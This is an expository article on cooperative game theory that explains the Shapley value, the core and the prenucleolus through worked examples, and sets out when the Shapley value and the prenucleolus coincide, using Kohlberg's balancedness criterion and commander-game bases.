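# When other ways of dividing a cooperative game's worth agree with the Shapley value

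## Cooperative games and why the Shapley value is the usual point of comparison

Cooperative game theory studies how a group that earns something together might divide it. It takes as given what every subgroup could earn by itself, and leaves aside the moves, timing and information studied in non-cooperative game theory. An allocation rule uses those amounts to set each member's share. Theorists usually compare other rules with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The best-known alternative that also gives a single allocation is the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, together with a close variant, the prenucleolus.

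These rules generally divide the same money differently, but on certain classes of games they always agree. A body of research identifies those classes and explains the agreement. The agreement is useful in practice because, where the Shapley value and the prenucleolus coincide, the Shapley value's explicit formula gives a division that also has the prenucleolus's guarantee of stability. In general, the prenucleolus has no explicit formula, and the Shapley value doesn't guarantee stability.

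### A game with three cities

A small example from Grabisch (2021), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, illustrates all the definitions. Three cities need a connection to a power plant. If each built its own, city 1 would pay 100, city 2 would pay 140 and city 3 would pay 130. The cheapest network for all three costs 150: a line from the plant to city 1 for 100, an extension to city 3 for 30, and another from there to city 2 for 20. By building together, the cities save 370 − 150 = 220. Cities 1 and 2 alone could save 90, cities 1 and 3 could save 100, and cities 2 and 3 could save 120.

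These savings form a game with transferable utility, or TU game, which consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that gives each set of players S, called a coalition, a worth v(S), with v(∅) = 0. "Transferable" means that a coalition's members can divide its worth freely, as they can with money. The set N is called the grand coalition.

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | N |
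|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 120 | −90 |

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is what the player adds by joining it, v(S with i) − v(S). City 1 adds nothing to the empty coalition, 90 to city 2, 100 to city 3, and 100 to cities 2 and 3 together.

The lower row of the table holds the dividends, often called Harsanyi dividends after John Harsanyi. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that its smaller subcoalitions do not already account for, so dividends are computed starting with the smallest coalitions. Single cities save nothing and have dividend 0, so each pair's dividend is its whole worth. The grand coalition's dividend is 220 − (90 + 100 + 120) = −90. The negative sign means that the pairs' savings overlap, and all three cities together save 90 less than the sum of the pairs'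 savings.

Dividends matter because they break any game into very simple ones. In the unanimity game on a coalition T, written u_T, a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Every game is the sum of the unanimity games, each multiplied by the dividend of its coalition, and there is only one way to write it so. The cities' game is

v = 90·u₁₂ + 100·u₁₃ + 120·u₂₃ − 90·u_N.

Cities 1 and 2 alone contain only the coalition {1,2}, so the formula gives them 90. The grand coalition contains all four coalitions, so it gets 220. In an additive game, each coalition's worth is the sum of fixed amounts for its members, so every coalition of two or more players has a dividend of zero and cooperation gains nothing.

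### The Shapley value by arrival orders and by dividends

Suppose the cities sign up one after another and each receives what its arrival adds. If city 2 comes first, then city 3, then city 1, they receive 0, 120 and 100 respectively. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all n! orders of arrival, of which there are six here.

| Order of arrival | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Average |
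|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 receives | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| City 2 receives | 90 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 75 |
| City 3 receives | 130 | 100 | 130 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

After these savings the cities pay 35, 65 and 50 towards the network, which covers its cost of 150.

Nobody needs to list the orders one by one. A particular coalition S with s members arrives ahead of player i, and everyone else after, in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders. Hence

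Sh_i(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The weights amount to a two-stage lottery: draw a size from 0 to n − 1 with equal chances, then draw a coalition of that size from the other players. City 1 adds 0 at size 0, an average of 95 at size 1 and 100 at size 2, and the mean of those three numbers is 65. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, glossed the value in just this way, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". (The Banzhaf value, common in the study of voting, gives every coalition of the others the same weight instead.)

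The route through dividends is shorter. Each coalition's dividend goes in equal parts to its members:

Sh_i(v) = Σ d(T)/|T|, over all coalitions T that contain i.

City 1 receives half of 90, half of 100 and a third of −90, or 45 + 50 − 30 = 65. City 2 receives 45 + 60 − 30 = 75, and city 3 receives 50 + 60 − 30 = 80.

The two calculations must agree. In the unanimity game on T, a member of T contributes 1 when it arrives last among the members of T and 0 otherwise. Each member is last in a fraction 1/|T| of the orders, so averaging over orders splits the 1 equally within T. A player's marginal contribution in a sum of games is the sum of its marginal contributions in those games, so the two calculations also agree for any combination of unanimity games.

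### Four axioms that leave one rule

Shapley arrived at the value from the other end, by listing properties that a fair rule should have:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same payment.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: the payments in the game v + w are the payments in v plus the payments in w.

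Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that the name "efficiency" does not always fit. If some coalitions do worse by merging, forming the grand coalition may waste money. The name fits superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common never lose by merging.

Shapley's theorem of 1953 is that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof shows where each of them does its work. Take a unanimity game multiplied by some number α. Players outside T add nothing, so they receive 0 by the null player axiom. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal amounts, and efficiency fixes that amount at α/|T|. In the cities' game this gives:

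| Piece of the game | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90·u₁₂ | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 100·u₁₃ | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 120·u₂₃ | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| −90·u_N | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Sum | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Additivity then forces the last row. A rule that satisfies the axioms has no freedom in any piece and none in the sum.

The argument requires the rule to cover the pieces as well as the game of interest, so a uniqueness theorem for all games does not prove uniqueness on a smaller class. Pintér (2018), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms single out the value on monotone games, where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, but not on strictly monotone games, where adding players always raises it.

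### Other routes to the same rule

In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, a 1982 working paper that preceded a 1985 journal article, Young replaced additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that a player's payment be at least as large in one game as in another if the player's marginal contributions are all at least as large. It implies marginality, which means that a player with identical marginal contributions in two games receives the same payment in both. The Shapley value is the only division rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality.

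The method of Pintér's proof, applied here to city 1, shows how so little can suffice. We first replace the cities' game with a second game in which the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 90, 100 and 100 and the grand coalition is worth 200. City 1's contributions are still 0, 90, 100 and 100, but cities 1 and 2 are now interchangeable. We then replace the second game with a third, in which every pair is worth 100 and the grand coalition is worth 210. City 3's contributions are the same as in the second game, and all three cities are now interchangeable, so each receives 70. By marginality, city 3 also receives 70 in the second game, where cities 1 and 2 share the remaining 130 equally, at 65 each. By marginality again, city 1 receives 65 in the original game.

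Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, derived the Shapley value from a potential P, which assigns one number to each game. The potential of a game without players is 0. In every other game, the players' contributions to the potential, P(N) − P(N without i), must add up to v(N). Only one function meets these conditions, and one can compute it recursively. P(N) is v(N) plus the potentials of the n games with one player removed, all divided by n. The potential is 45 for cities 1 and 2, 50 for cities 1 and 3, and 60 for cities 2 and 3, so for all three cities P = (220 + 45 + 50 + 60)/3 = 125. City 1's contribution is 125 − 60 = 65, city 2's is 125 − 50 = 75, and city 3's is 125 − 45 = 80. These contributions again equal the Shapley payments, as they do in every game.

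The potential also led Hart and Mas-Colell to characterise the Shapley value by consistency. Suppose some players take what a rule gives them and leave, and the rest play a reduced game over what remains. The rule is consistent if the remaining players still receive the same amounts as before. The Shapley value is the only consistent rule that, in two-player games, gives each player their stand-alone worth plus half the gain from cooperation.

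### Excess, core and prenucleolus

None of these axioms accounts for the possibility that a coalition might leave. To include it, we use the coalition's excess, which is its worth minus the sum of its members' payments. A positive excess means that the members could earn more by themselves, and the excess can be read as the size of their complaint. At the payments (65, 75, 80), cities 1 and 2 receive 140 and could save 90 as a pair, so their excess is −50. The excess is −45 for cities 1 and 3 and −35 for cities 2 and 3.

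The core is the set of efficient payoff vectors at which no coalition has a positive excess. In the cities' game, it contains every division of the 220 that gives city 1 between 0 and 100, city 2 between 0 and 120, and city 3 between 0 and 130. In other games the core is empty. Suppose three players decide by majority, and any two of them can secure a prize of 1. A payoff vector in the core would have to give each pair at least 1. Each player belongs to two pairs, so adding the three requirements shows that twice the total payment must be at least 3, but the total is 1, so twice the total is only 2.

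The prenucleolus is always a single point, whether or not the core is empty. It is the efficient payoff vector that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest among the vectors that remain, and so on. In the cities' game, the excess of a pair depends only on the payment to the city left out. It is x₁ − 100 for cities 2 and 3, x₂ − 120 for cities 1 and 3, and x₃ − 130 for cities 1 and 2. These excesses always sum to 220 − 350 = −130, so the largest cannot fall below −43⅓, and it reaches that level only when all three are equal. The prenucleolus is therefore (56⅔, 76⅔, 86⅔), where the single cities' excesses are lower still. The Shapley value leaves cities 2 and 3 with an excess of −35. To reduce that excess, the prenucleolus pays 8⅓ less to city 1 than the Shapley value does.

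Schmeidler's nucleolus uses the same minimisation but considers only payoffs that give each player at least the worth of acting alone. Such payoffs exist only if v(N) is at least the sum of the stand-alone worths, so some games have no nucleolus, though every game has exactly one prenucleolus. The two agree exactly when the prenucleolus gives every player at least their stand-alone worth. This always happens when the core is non-empty, because a payoff is in the core exactly when it has no positive excess. The minimisation therefore selects a core payoff, and every core payoff meets this condition.

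The prenucleolus and nucleolus differ when {1,2} is worth 2, the grand coalition 1, and every other coalition 0. The pair {1,2} has excess 1 + x₃ and player 3 alone has excess −x₃. The larger of the two is smallest at x₃ = −½, so the prenucleolus is (¾, ¾, −½), which gives player 3 less than its stand-alone worth of 0. The nucleolus must give each player at least their stand-alone worth, so it is (½, ½, 0). The Shapley value is (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), so it can also leave a player worse off than acting alone. This never happens in a superadditive game, because each marginal contribution is at least the player's stand-alone worth.

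The Shapley value and the prenucleolus are both covariant: if we multiply every coalition's worth by a positive number a and then add bᵢ for each member i, player i's payment changes from xᵢ to a·xᵢ + bᵢ. Changing the currency or giving players fixed endowments therefore does not affect whether the two rules agree, so we can set each player's stand-alone worth to zero when comparing them.

### Convex games

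The cities' Shapley value lies in the core because their game is convex, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. City 3, for example, adds 0 on its own, 100 to city 1, 120 to city 2 and 130 to the two together. Shapley showed in 1971 that the Shapley value of every convex game is in the core.

The proof takes one order of arrival and one coalition S. When a member of S arrives, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps with some outsiders. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much as it would have added to the earlier members of S alone. These lower bounds sum to v(S), so the members of S together receive at least v(S). Since S was arbitrary, every order of arrival produces a point of the core, and an average of core points is also in the core.

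Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to be in the core. Abe and Nakada (2018), in *Generalized Potentials, Value, and Core*, give an exact condition in terms of dividends. For each coalition T, they multiply the dividend of every coalition not wholly inside T by the fraction of its members who belong to T, and add the results. The Shapley value is in the core if and only if none of these sums is negative. Each sum equals the total the Shapley value gives T's members minus T's worth. For cities 1 and 2, the sum is 50 + 60 − 60 = 50, the negative of the excess found above.

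A rule's payoff vector can lie in the core and still differ from another rule's. The core of the cities' game is a five-sided region, and both (65, 75, 80) and (56⅔, 76⅔, 86⅔) lie inside it. Two rules coincide on a game only if they give the same payoff vector, and convexity does not ensure that.

### The case for the Shapley value as benchmark

Every TU game has exactly one Shapley value. The same is true of the prenucleolus, but not of the core. Unlike the prenucleolus, the Shapley value has an explicit formula and is linear, so rescaling or adding games rescales or adds the payments. Because of this linearity, the value on all games follows from its value on unanimity games, where the required players split the worth equally. Computing the prenucleolus generally requires a sequence of linear programs, each of which fixes some excesses before the next begins. The Shapley formula can also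 be laborious, since with 30 players it has more than 500 million terms per player, but structure in the dividends often reduces it to a line or two.

The Shapley value is also the usual point of comparison because several arguments lead to it. Shapley's axioms, Young's marginality, and Hart and Mas-Colell's potential and consistency start from different ideas, so a critic who rejects one still has to answer the others.

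In *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, Feys (2026) measures how closely a rival rule's departure from the Shapley value resembles a simple move towards equal division of v(N). For four players, the score is about 1 per cent for the Banzhaf value and about 38 per cent for the CIS value, which gives each player their stand-alone worth plus an equal share of what is left. It is 99.6 per cent for the solidarity value, which averages marginal contributions within each coalition. Feys compares only linear rules, arguing that virtually every rule under study is linear. This excludes the Shapley value's main rival, the prenucleolus, which is not linear.

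### The case against it, and the replies

In the glove game, the Shapley value differs from the prenucleolus and lies outside the core. Players 1 and 2 each own a right-hand glove, player 3 owns a left-hand glove, and a pair is worth 1. The coalitions {1,3}, {2,3} and N are therefore worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Player 3 completes the pair in four of the six arrival orders, and players 1 and 2 do so in one order each, so the Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The core contains only the point (0, 0, 1), which is also the prenucleolus. Under the Shapley value, players 1 and 3 together receive 5/6, although they could earn 1 without player 2.

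Defenders of the core and the prenucleolus conclude that the Shapley division would not last, because player 3 can make the owners of the two right-hand gloves compete until the price of their gloves falls to zero. The usual reply is that the Shapley value was never meant to predict the outcome of such a contest. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Serrano similarly presents the core as an answer to what one should expect to happen and the Shapley value as an answer to what players ought to receive, while conceding that this oversimplifies. Giving players 1 and 2 a payment of 1/6 each also has some merit. If they agreed to act as one, they would face player 3 as equals in a two-player game and could expect ½ between them. The core ignores that possibility and gives them nothing, while the Shapley value gives them ⅓ together, which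 lies between 0 and ½.

The other main objection concerns additivity. Grabisch calls it "not very natural" in this setting, and Serrano finds it has less normative content than any of the other axioms. Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, finds the justifications for the other three axioms convincing but accepts that some may disagree with the one for additivity. The usual justification is that if the players play v today and w tomorrow, their total payoffs should be the same whether the two days are considered separately or together. But the proof applies the axiom to games that nobody would play, such as the one in which three cities jointly lose 90.

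The prenucleolus is efficient, treats interchangeable players alike and gives null players nothing. By Shapley's theorem, the Shapley value is the only additive rule with these three properties, so the prenucleolus, which is a different rule, is not additive. In the glove game, for example, the dividends are 1 for {1,3}, 1 for {2,3} and −1 for N. The two rules agree on each of the three corresponding pieces, and the allocations for the pieces sum to (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), which is the Shapley value of the whole game. The prenucleolus of the whole game is (0, 0, 1).

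Defenders of the Shapley value have tried to weaken the additivity axiom or do without it. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms still determine the value when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game in question. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replaced additivity with immunity to manipulation, which requires that no coalition gain by shifting worth among its own subcoalitions or by having a lower worth. Together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, this requirement again yields the Shapley value. Young argued that marginality is much weaker than additivity and the null player axiom combined, and only slightly stronger than the null player axiom alone.

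Of these, Young's reply seems the strongest, because it replaces a mathematical convenience with a recognisable idea of fairness, rewarding players for what they contribute. But a defender of the prenucleolus can also reject marginality, on the ground that a player's bargaining position depends on what the others can do without that player. Feys questions the null player axiom too, suggesting that a member of society who cannot contribute may still be entitled to a share of the surplus.

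Bargaining theory supports the Shapley value in a different way. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) models a game in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. In the simplest version, a proposer who is refused leaves with nothing, and the others start again without that player. If the three cities bargain this way and city 1 proposes, it must offer cities 2 and 3 the 120 they could expect without it, and it keeps 100. If city 2 proposes, it must offer city 1 50, half of the 100 that cities 1 and 3 would save together. If city 3 proposes, it must offer city 1 45, half of the 90 that cities 1 and 2 would save. City 1's expected payment is therefore (100 + 50 + 45)/3 = 65, which is its Shapley value. Self-interested play leads to the Shapley value under these rules, but other procedures lead to points of the core.

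Defenders of the Shapley value can cite an example against the nucleolus by Nimrod Megiddo, which Young reports. In it, the worth of the grand coalition rises, every other worth stays the same, and some player's nucleolus payment falls. Under the Shapley value, each player would receive an equal share of the increase. Those who prefer the nucleolus accept this drawback because the nucleolus is always in the core when the core is nonempty.

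In some games the prenucleolus and the Shapley value are the same. Grabisch computes the prenucleolus of a game in which each of three players is worth 4 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 8, 12 and 16, and the grand coalition is worth 24. At the equal division (8, 8, 8), the largest excess is 0, for the pair {2,3}. Moving 2 units from player 1 to the other two, one each, lowers it to −2. It can't fall further because player 1 alone now has the same excess, so player 1's payment is fixed at 6. The next largest excess is −3, for the pair {1,3}, and moving one more unit from player 2 to player 3 lowers it to −4. The prenucleolus is therefore (6, 8, 10). To find the Shapley value, we split each coalition's dividend equally among its members. The dividends are 4 for each single player, 0, 4 and 8 for the pairs, and 0 for the grand coalition, so the payments are 4 + 0 + 2, 4 + 0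 + 4 and 4 + 2 + 4, or (6, 8, 10).

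## How to test whether a rule agrees with the Shapley value

In the last example, we checked agreement by computing both rules and comparing the results. This method covers only one game at a time and always requires the harder of the two computations. A better test starts from the Shapley value alone. It works for any covariant rule, and for the prenucleolus it leads to an exact condition for agreement.

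### Subtracting the Shapley value

Suppose we pay the players their Shapley values and look at what remains. In the remaining game w, each coalition's worth is its worth in v minus its members' Shapley payments:

w(S) = v(S) − Σ Sh_i(v), over all players i in S.

The game w is v minus the additive game in which each player i is worth Sh_i(v), so a covariant rule φ satisfies φ_i(w) = φ_i(v) − Sh_i(v). The rule therefore agrees with the Shapley value on v exactly when it gives every player zero in w.

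The worths in w are familiar numbers, because v(S) minus the payments to S is the excess of S at the Shapley value. For the three cities they are:

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth in v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Worth in w | −65 | −75 | −80 | −50 | −45 | −35 | 0 |

The prenucleolus of w is (−8⅓, 1⅔, 6⅔), which is the difference between the prenucleolus and the Shapley value of the original game. This difference isn't zero, so the two rules give different results for that game.

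The test fails for rules that are not covariant. Equal division, for example, gives every player v(N)/n. Since w(N) is always 0, equal division gives everyone zero in w, whatever the original game was. But in the original game with the cities, it gives each city 73⅓ rather than its Shapley value.

The same subtraction works for the core. The Shapley value of v is in the core of v exactly when the zero vector is in the core of w, a fact that Abe and Nakada (2021) use in *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games*.

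### Games whose Shapley value is zero

Every player's Shapley value in w is zero, so we only need to study games with this property. A game with n players consists of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition. Setting the n Shapley values to zero imposes n linear equations. These equations are independent because additive games can produce any payoff vector, as Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) point out in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*. The games with zero Shapley value therefore form a linear space of dimension 2ⁿ − 1 − n, which is 4 for three players, 11 for four and 1,013 for ten.

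*A new basis and the Shapley value* (Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo, 2016) gives a simple set of building blocks for this space. They are the commander games c_T, one for each coalition T with at least two members. In c_T, a coalition earns 1 if it contains exactly one member of T and 0 otherwise. Suppose the players arrive one by one in random order. The first member of T to arrive adds 1, the second removes it, and nobody else changes anything. Each member of T is as likely to come first as second, so every player's average contribution is zero.

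There are 2ⁿ − 1 − n coalitions with two or more members, which is exactly the dimension of the space. Yokote and colleagues showed that the commander games form a basis, so every game with zero Shapley value is a combination of the commander games on these coalitions, in only one way. The commander game on a single player is the additive game that gives this player 1. Every game v therefore has a unique expression

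v = Σ Sh_i(v)·c_i + Σ d_T·c_T,

where the first sum runs over the players and the second over the coalitions with at least two members. The coefficients of the single players are the Shapley payments, and the other coefficients have no effect on the Shapley value. In the cities' game,

w = −15·c₁₂ − 20·c₁₃ − 30·c₂₃ − 30·c_N.

When city 1 is alone, it is the only member present from each of {1,2}, {1,3} and N, so its worth in w is −15 − 20 − 30 = −65, as in the table.

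Béal and colleagues built a different basis for the same space from games in which a coalition earns a reward if it contains all but exactly one member of T. The last two members of T to arrive make opposite contributions, and each player's average contribution is again zero. Either basis can be used to solve the inverse problem of finding all games with a given Shapley value. For example, the games with Shapley value (65, 75, 80) are the additive game with those payments plus any linear combination of the four basis games.

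### Kohlberg's criterion

We still need to know when the prenucleolus of w is zero. In 1971, Elon Kohlberg published a criterion for checking whether a payoff vector is the nucleolus or prenucleolus without solving the minimisation problem. It uses balanced collections of coalitions. A collection is balanced if we can give each of its coalitions a positive weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The three pairs in a three-player game are balanced with weights of ½, and any partition of the players is balanced with weights of 1. The collection containing only {2,3} is not balanced, because it leaves out player 1.

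An efficient payoff vector x is the prenucleolus exactly when, for every number t, the coalitions whose excess at x is at least t form a balanced collection, if there are any. This test leaves out the empty coalition and N.

To see why, suppose we move money between players, so that the changes in their payments sum to zero. In a balanced collection, the weighted sum of the coalitions' gains includes each player's change with a total weight of one, so it is also zero. So if no coalition in the collection loses, none can gain. We start with the coalitions that have the largest excess at x. A payoff vector that does at least as well as x cannot raise any of these excesses, so by balancedness it cannot lower any either. The same argument applies each time we add the coalitions with the next largest excess. Eventually the collection includes every single-player coalition, so the payoff vector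 must equal x.

Conversely, if one of the collections is not balanced, then by linear programming duality some transfer benefits at least one coalition in it and harms none of the others. If the transfer is small enough, it reduces an excess of at least t and keeps the excesses outside the collection below t, so the original vector was not the prenucleolus.

Nguyen (2016), in *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus*, works through a game in which each of three players is worth 1 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 7, 4 and 5, and the grand coalition is worth 12. At the payments (4, 5, 3), the excesses are:

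| Excess | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| −2 | {1,2} and {3} |
| −3 | {1}, {1,3} and {2,3} |
| −4 | {2} |

The coalitions {1,2} and {3} form a partition, so they are balanced. The collection remains balanced when we add {1}, {1,3} and {2,3}, with weights of ½ on {1,2} and {2,3} and ¼ on the other three. Adding {2} gives the full list of coalitions, which is also balanced, so (4, 5, 3) is the prenucleolus. At (4½, 4½, 3) the largest excess is still −2, for the same two coalitions, but the next is −2½, for {2,3} alone. Among these three coalitions, player 1 belongs only to {1,2}, which must have weight 1. Player 2 belongs to both {1,2} and {2,3}, so no weight is left for {2,3}. The collection is therefore not balanced, and (4½, 4½, 3) fails the criterion at the second step.

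When all payments are zero, a coalition's excess is its worth, so Kohlberg's criterion and the subtraction test together imply that *the prenucleolus agrees with the Shapley value on v if and only if, for every t, either no coalitions are worth at least t in w or those coalitions form a balanced collection*. Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo (2017), in *Coincidence of the Shapley value with other solutions satisfying covariance*, identified the necessary and sufficient condition for the two rules to agree on a general TU game and worked it out for three applied allocation problems.

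The first step is often enough. In the cities' game, the coalition with the highest worth in w is {2,3}, at −35, and it leaves out city 1, so the rules disagree. In the glove game, {1,3} and {2,3} have the highest worth in w, at 1/6 each. Players 1 and 2 would each need a weight of 1 on their own pair, giving player 3 a total of 2 instead of 1, so the rules disagree here too.

A complete check may have to sort all 2ⁿ coalitions. By Nguyen's estimate, it becomes time-consuming above 15 players and almost impossible, in general, above 25. Nguyen proposed a version with at most n − 1 balancedness checks. Once a collection is balanced, the total payment to each of its coalitions is fixed, and so is the total for any coalition that we can compute from theirs, so later steps can skip those coalitions. *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus: A Correct Approach* (2017) replied that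 Nguyen had not proved that the test on the smaller collections is both necessary and sufficient. The shortcut seems sound for the prenucleolus, because a coalition whose total cannot change does not affect the rest of the comparison. Forming the collections can still require a search through exponentially many coalitions.

### Equal excess for a coalition and its complement

Most proofs that a rule agrees with the Shapley value on a whole class of games use a condition that is much easier to check. The complement of a coalition S, written N − S, is the set of players outside S.

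**Lemma.** If every coalition has the same excess as its complement at an efficient payoff vector x, then x is the prenucleolus.

*Proof.* Change x to any other efficient payoff vector. Among the coalitions whose total payment changes, choose one, S, that had the largest excess at x. Its complement had the same excess. The total paid to all players is fixed, so whatever S gains its complement loses, and one of the two ends up with a larger excess than before. Every coalition whose excess at x was larger than that of S keeps the same excess. The new vector is therefore worse than x at the first place where the two ordered lists of excesses differ. ∎

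Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami (2005), in *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value*, prove the same fact in terms of bargaining. They show that if a coalition objects to x by proposing a division that gives it more, its complement always has a valid counterobjection. Kohlberg's criterion gives an even shorter proof. Each collection contains the complement of every coalition in it, so it consists of two-part partitions of the players. With k partitions, a weight of 1/k on each coalition balances the collection.

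Applied to w, the lemma says that the Shapley value is the prenucleolus whenever w(S) = w(N − S) for every S. Kar and colleagues give an example in which players 1 and 3 are worth 1 each alone and also 1 together, while player 2 is worth nothing alone. The pair {1,2} is worth 3, {2,3} is worth 2, and the grand coalition is worth 4. The dividends are 1, 0 and 1 for the single players, 2 for {1,2}, −1 for {1,3}, 1 for {2,3} and 0 for N. Splitting them equally gives the Shapley value:

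- Player 1 receives 1 + 1 − ½ = 1½.
- Player 2 receives 0 + 1 + ½ = 1½.
- Player 3 receives 1 − ½ + ½ = 1.

After the subtraction, each coalition has the same worth as its complement:

| Coalition | Worth in w | Complement | Worth in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 − 1½ = −½ | {2,3} | 2 − 2½ = −½ |
| {2} | 0 − 1½ = −1½ | {1,3} | 1 − 2½ = −1½ |
| {3} | 1 − 1 = 0 | {1,2} | 3 − 3 = 0 |

We therefore know, without computing it, that the prenucleolus is also (1½, 1½, 1). In terms of commander games, w = −c₁₂ + ½·c₁₃ − ½·c₂₃. The coefficient of the commander game on N is 0, and that game is the only one of the four that gives a coalition and its complement different worths. In the cities' game its coefficient is −30, so each single city is worth 30 less in w than the other two together.

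This example is not convex, because player 1 adds 3 when joining player 2 alone but only 2 when joining players 2 and 3 together. Convexity is therefore not necessary for agreement, and the cities' game showed that it is not sufficient either.

If every coalition has the same worth in w as its complement, the rules agree with the Shapley value. Games with this property are called PS games, and proving that a whole class of games has it proves agreement on that class. The rules can also agree on games without it. In the three-player majority game, the Shapley value is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so in w each pair is worth ⅓ and each single player −⅓. No pair has the same worth as its complement, but the collection of the three pairs is balanced, as is the collection of all six coalitions, and the rules agree.

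We can rule out agreement by showing that a necessary condition fails. The simplest such condition is that the coalitions with the highest worth in w form a balanced collection. The cities' game and the glove game both violate it. The condition on Kohlberg's full list of collections is both necessary and sufficient. Much of the literature offers only sufficient conditions. For example, Yokote and Funaki (2015) derive some in *Several bases of a game space* from games in which a coalition earns a reward if it contains exactly k members of T. These games range from the commander games at k = 1 to the unanimity games at k = |T|.

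### Why agreement does not survive addition

If a rule is linear, the difference between its payments and the Shapley payments is also linear, so the games on which the two rules agree form a linear space. For example, the Banzhaf value is linear and pays each member of T 1/2^(|T|−1) in the unanimity game on T. This is ½ for a pair and ¼ for three players, while the Shapley value gives ½ and ⅓. So in a three-player game, the two values agree exactly when the dividend of the grand coalition is zero.

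The prenucleolus doesn't behave this way. It agrees with the Shapley value on the unanimity game of {1,2}, where both give (½, ½, 0), and on the unanimity game of {1,2,3}, where both give (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In the sum of the two games, {1,2} is worth 1, the grand coalition is worth 2 and every other coalition is worth 0. The Shapley value is (5/6, 5/6, 1/3), but the prenucleolus is (3/4, 3/4, 1/2). The worths after subtraction explain the difference:

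| Game | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁₂ minus its Shapley value | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| u_N minus its Shapley value | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Sum | −5/6 | −5/6 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −7/6 | −7/6 |

In the first row, {3} and {1,2} share the highest worth and form a balanced collection. In the second, the three single-player coalitions do the same. But the two games rank the coalitions differently, with {1,2} at the top in the first and at the bottom in the second. In the sum, {3} alone has the highest worth, and the collection containing only {3} is not balanced. The prenucleolus moves 1/6 to player 3, which makes the excesses of {3} and {1,2} both −1/2.

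Addition does preserve agreement when two games rank the coalitions in the same way after we subtract the members' Shapley payoffs from each coalition's worth. Suppose we fix a ranking of the coalitions, with ties allowed, such that the coalitions at or above each rank form a balanced collection. By Kohlberg's criterion, the rules agree on every game with zero Shapley value whose worths follow this ranking. Sums and positive multiples of these games also follow the ranking, so the games form a convex cone. There are finitely many rankings, so once we add back the additive games, the games on which the two rules agree form a finite union of convex cones.

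Chang and Tseng (2011), in *On the coincidence property*, constructed cones of this kind for the Shapley value and the nucleolus. They start with a game in which the coalitions in some collection are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Suppose the Shapley value gives every player zero in this game. If each coalition of size s in the collection has weight (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!/(n − 1)!, then the weights of the coalitions containing a given player add up to the same total for every player. Rescaling makes that total 1, so the collection is balanced and the two rules agree on the game. Chang and Tseng used such games to generate larger regions of agreement. With three players, four of these regions together contain every game on which the rules agree.

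The games whose Shapley value is in the core form a single cone. The Shapley value is in the core when no coalition has a positive worth in w, and if this holds for two games, it also holds for their sum. So if the Shapley value equals the prenucleolus and is in the core in each of two games, it is also in the core of their sum, though it may no longer be the prenucleolus.

Two rules can agree on each of two games but disagree on their sum, which limits how one can prove agreement. Shapley's uniqueness proof checks each unanimity game and adds up the results. For the prenucleolus, this method would wrongly imply agreement with the Shapley value on every game, because the two rules agree on every unanimity game but disagree on most games. Each class of games therefore needs a proof that works directly with the excesses of the games in that class.

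### What agreement saves in computation

Computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the number of players would also yield fast algorithms for many problems that have none known. Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games*, list flow games, minimum-cost spanning tree games and weighted threshold games among the hard cases. On a class of games where the nucleolus equals the Shapley value, the Shapley formula can be used to compute it instead.

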